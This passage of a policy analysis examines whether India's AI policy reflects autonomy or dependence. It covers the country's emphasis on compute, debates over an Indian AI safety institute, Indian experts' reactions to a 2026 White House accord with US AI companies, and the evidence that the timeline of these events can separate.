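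Autonomy and dependence have different implications for testing AI models, although people often mention them together. A government that wanted autonomy would want to examine foreign models itself, much as a country that imports medicines tests them in its own laboratory. If it felt dependent, it might instead avoid such testing so as not to annoy the companies and countries that supply it.

India's behaviour has looked more like dependence. It joined Pax Silica, reported American assurances of continued access after the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models, and raised trusted access in its statement with Japan a few weeks later. India has also spread its risks by arranging computing power from Japan and the United Arab Emirates.

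The US cap on chip sales can't have started India's emphasis on compute, though it could have sustained it. The Indian cabinet gave compute 44% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget in March 2024, and Washington issued the cap in January 2025 and scrapped it that May. On 10 April 2025, while the cap was still pending, Carnegie India brought together officials from both countries, companies, lawyers and civil society groups to discuss the planned US–India roadmap on AI infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment published the results under the names of Rudra Chaudhuri and Amlan Mohanty, who had both written about an Indian safety institute the year before. They are only two people, but they were among those in Delhi most likely to raise model testing with American officials, and that spring they were working on data centres.

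This explanation is hard to distinguish from a simple preference for access, since both would lead to compute deals. The terms of the deals give mixed evidence. The Emirati supercomputer will keep its data under Indian jurisdiction, which matters if India wants autonomy, but the Japanese one stays under a Japanese institute's management, which is fine if India only wants more computing capacity.

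### What an Indian safety institute is for

Two essays from 2024 set out the main options for India. In June, soon after the Seoul summit, Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued that India should set up its own AI safety institute. They wrote that the planned international network would let governments share testing resources, exchange findings and track harms. They also said an institute would keep India involved in the discussions it had joined at Bletchley and Seoul, and provide the expert staff and institutional support that the Mission's planned safety tools needed.

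Mohanty and Bharadwaj also expected companies to support the idea. An Indian developer would find it easier to sell abroad if it could have its product tested at home by methods other countries recognised. Good testing might also reduce pressure for heavier regulation. This argument is more commercial than those usually heard in Britain, and it would have suited a government that cares about growth.

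In September, Chaudhuri described two camps. One thought that an institute on India's terms would help global cooperation, encourage other developing countries to follow, and supply testing skills that the government lacked. The other, which included policymakers as well as companies, feared that an institute would become another bureaucracy and end up making rules. Some in this camp asked whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to.

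Chaudhuri's own proposal was meant to avoid the argument. India could build on a leading technology university or a hub for social projects, without copying other countries or even calling the result an institute. It could have laboratories for agriculture, water and health, where engineers from Kenya and Nauru could work alongside Germans and Americans, using cheap computing power and adapting open models with local data. Ministries would continue to regulate.

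This would have addressed the fear of bureaucracy and given India something to offer poorer countries. Chaudhuri also wanted it to meet the safety needs in the Bletchley declaration, but the essay doesn't explain who would test the models. Suppose a Kenyan team at the hub had the computers, data and support it needed to build a chatbot that advises farmers on pesticides. Someone else would still have to test whether the chatbot ever recommends a lethal dose, and a foreign safety institute would want to work with that person.

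The institute that the government designed in 2025 looked more like Chaudhuri's proposal than like the British model, because it had a network of outside cells and no stated duty to assess AI models. The governance guidelines of November 2025 give it a technical support role. The ministry may not have followed the essay, since the same worries about bureaucracy could have led to the same design.

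Other writers expected more from the institute. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* expressed hope that it would act as a bridge between developed and developing countries and promote safety measures suited to emerging economies. The article described the institute as part of a global network but also called for it to focus on domestic problems. These aims could compete for the same few staff, at least in the early years.

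By September 2026 the debate had moved on from whether India should have an institute. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to use legislation to shape AI safety in a way that would benefit India and set an example for emerging economies. The Hindustan Times piece of 1 October expressed a similar concern, so the ambition to lead developing countries had survived from 2024. The main change was that critics now wanted people who could inspect a model and would not settle for a hub for applications.

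### The White House accord

The debate sharpened after 29 September 2026, when President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six American companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the commitments are voluntary and that "super intelligence" here again means AI in general. In Axios, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (Business Standard, 2026), the companies promised to monitor their models with internal controls, set up oversight teams, allow independent external audits and give their boards a role in oversight. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

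The accord is therefore a pact between a president and companies from one country. India could not sign it and could only decide whether to write something similar. The accord is also separate from the San Francisco Declaration, which ten governments signed nearly seven weeks later.

The Indian experts whom the Press Trust of India interviewed that week mostly wanted India to adopt a similar commitment with different terms. Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs the technology industry association Nasscom, suggested that India use a domestic commitment as a step towards a global understanding on AI safety. Soumen Mandal of Counterpoint Research wanted any commitment to include tests before deployment, independent audits, reports of serious problems and named people responsible for risks. Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat put more weight on whether AI works reliably in India's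 languages and whether companies exploit people who know little about it.

If only Indian developers such as Sarvam and Gnani signed an Indian copy of the American accord, it would leave out the foreign models that India mostly uses. Ganesh Gopalan, who runs Gnani, wants global models to face the same rules as Indian ones because they compete for the same customers. India might also benefit from the American accord without copying it. If the six companies published their external audits, Indian testers could see what the auditors had checked and spend their own money on the rest, such as fraud in Telugu.

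The experts disagreed about whether voluntary promises would be enough. Velamakanni called voluntary approaches "necessary but woefully insufficient" and pointed to medicines and aviation, where competent regulators had improved safety without stopping innovation. Velamakanni also wanted to prevent catastrophes without denying people in India and other developing countries access to frontier models. That position combines concern about extreme risks with the older Indian concern about access, which suggests that the two can be compatible.

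Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the experts' main worries included large-scale cyberattacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, as well as deepfakes, fraud and loss of privacy. This is some evidence against the idea that Indians see frontier risks as a rich country's problem, but it comes from a handful of people in business who were speaking just after a summer of alarming incidents.

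The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the government's view on 8 October, when he promised the consultation paper that MeitY later delayed. The paper would focus on safety "related to AI use", covering deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users and psychological disorders. Vaishnaw said that industry must take primary responsibility and that law alone couldn't regulate AI, so India needed a "techno-legal solution", meaning rules combined with technical safeguards. In the same remarks, he announced a first tender for 5,000 processors towards an estimated need of 10,000.

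The government imposes binding rules when it is worried enough. In February 2026 it required online platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it, so it is hard to describe India as opposed to AI safety rules in general. Officials have acted fastest on harms that Indian voters can see on their phones, whereas testing whether an unreleased model can design a pathogen addresses a harm that nobody has seen yet.

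### What the dates can separate

India was putting compute ahead of safety before most of the outside pressures appeared. Negotiators were stressing access in December 2023, the cabinet approved a Mission budget that favoured compute over safety in March 2024, and the American benchmark plan was no longer being mentioned by that June. Britain and the United States reorganised their institutes only in 2025. The American chip cap and the institutes' turn towards security may have reinforced India's priorities, but they came too late to have caused them.

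A preference for access fits those early dates best. A shortage of testers fits them too, because India had no safety institute until 2025. The lack of a frontier developer is harder to judge by timing because India lacked one throughout, so it also can't explain why India became more interested in evaluation in 2026. The power of Mythos and the sudden loss of access to American models in June are more likely causes. This supports the view that dependence now influences Indian policy, whatever began the pattern.

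The present evidence doesn't show whether India thought testing unimportant or thought it important but couldn't find the staff. Either could have led to a tiny budget, an institute without a named director and no joint tests. Knowing how India came to be absent from the international network would help to distinguish between the two explanations. If the members invited India and it declined, that would be good evidence of choice. If it wanted to accept but had nobody to send, the problem was capacity. If it applied and the members turned it down, the explanation would lie with its partners or its weak position.

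Drafts of the New Delhi declaration would also help explain why it leaves out "safety". If the first Indian draft already omitted the word, India probably preferred to leave it out. If the word was there until American negotiators commented on the text, India may have dropped it to get the United States to sign.
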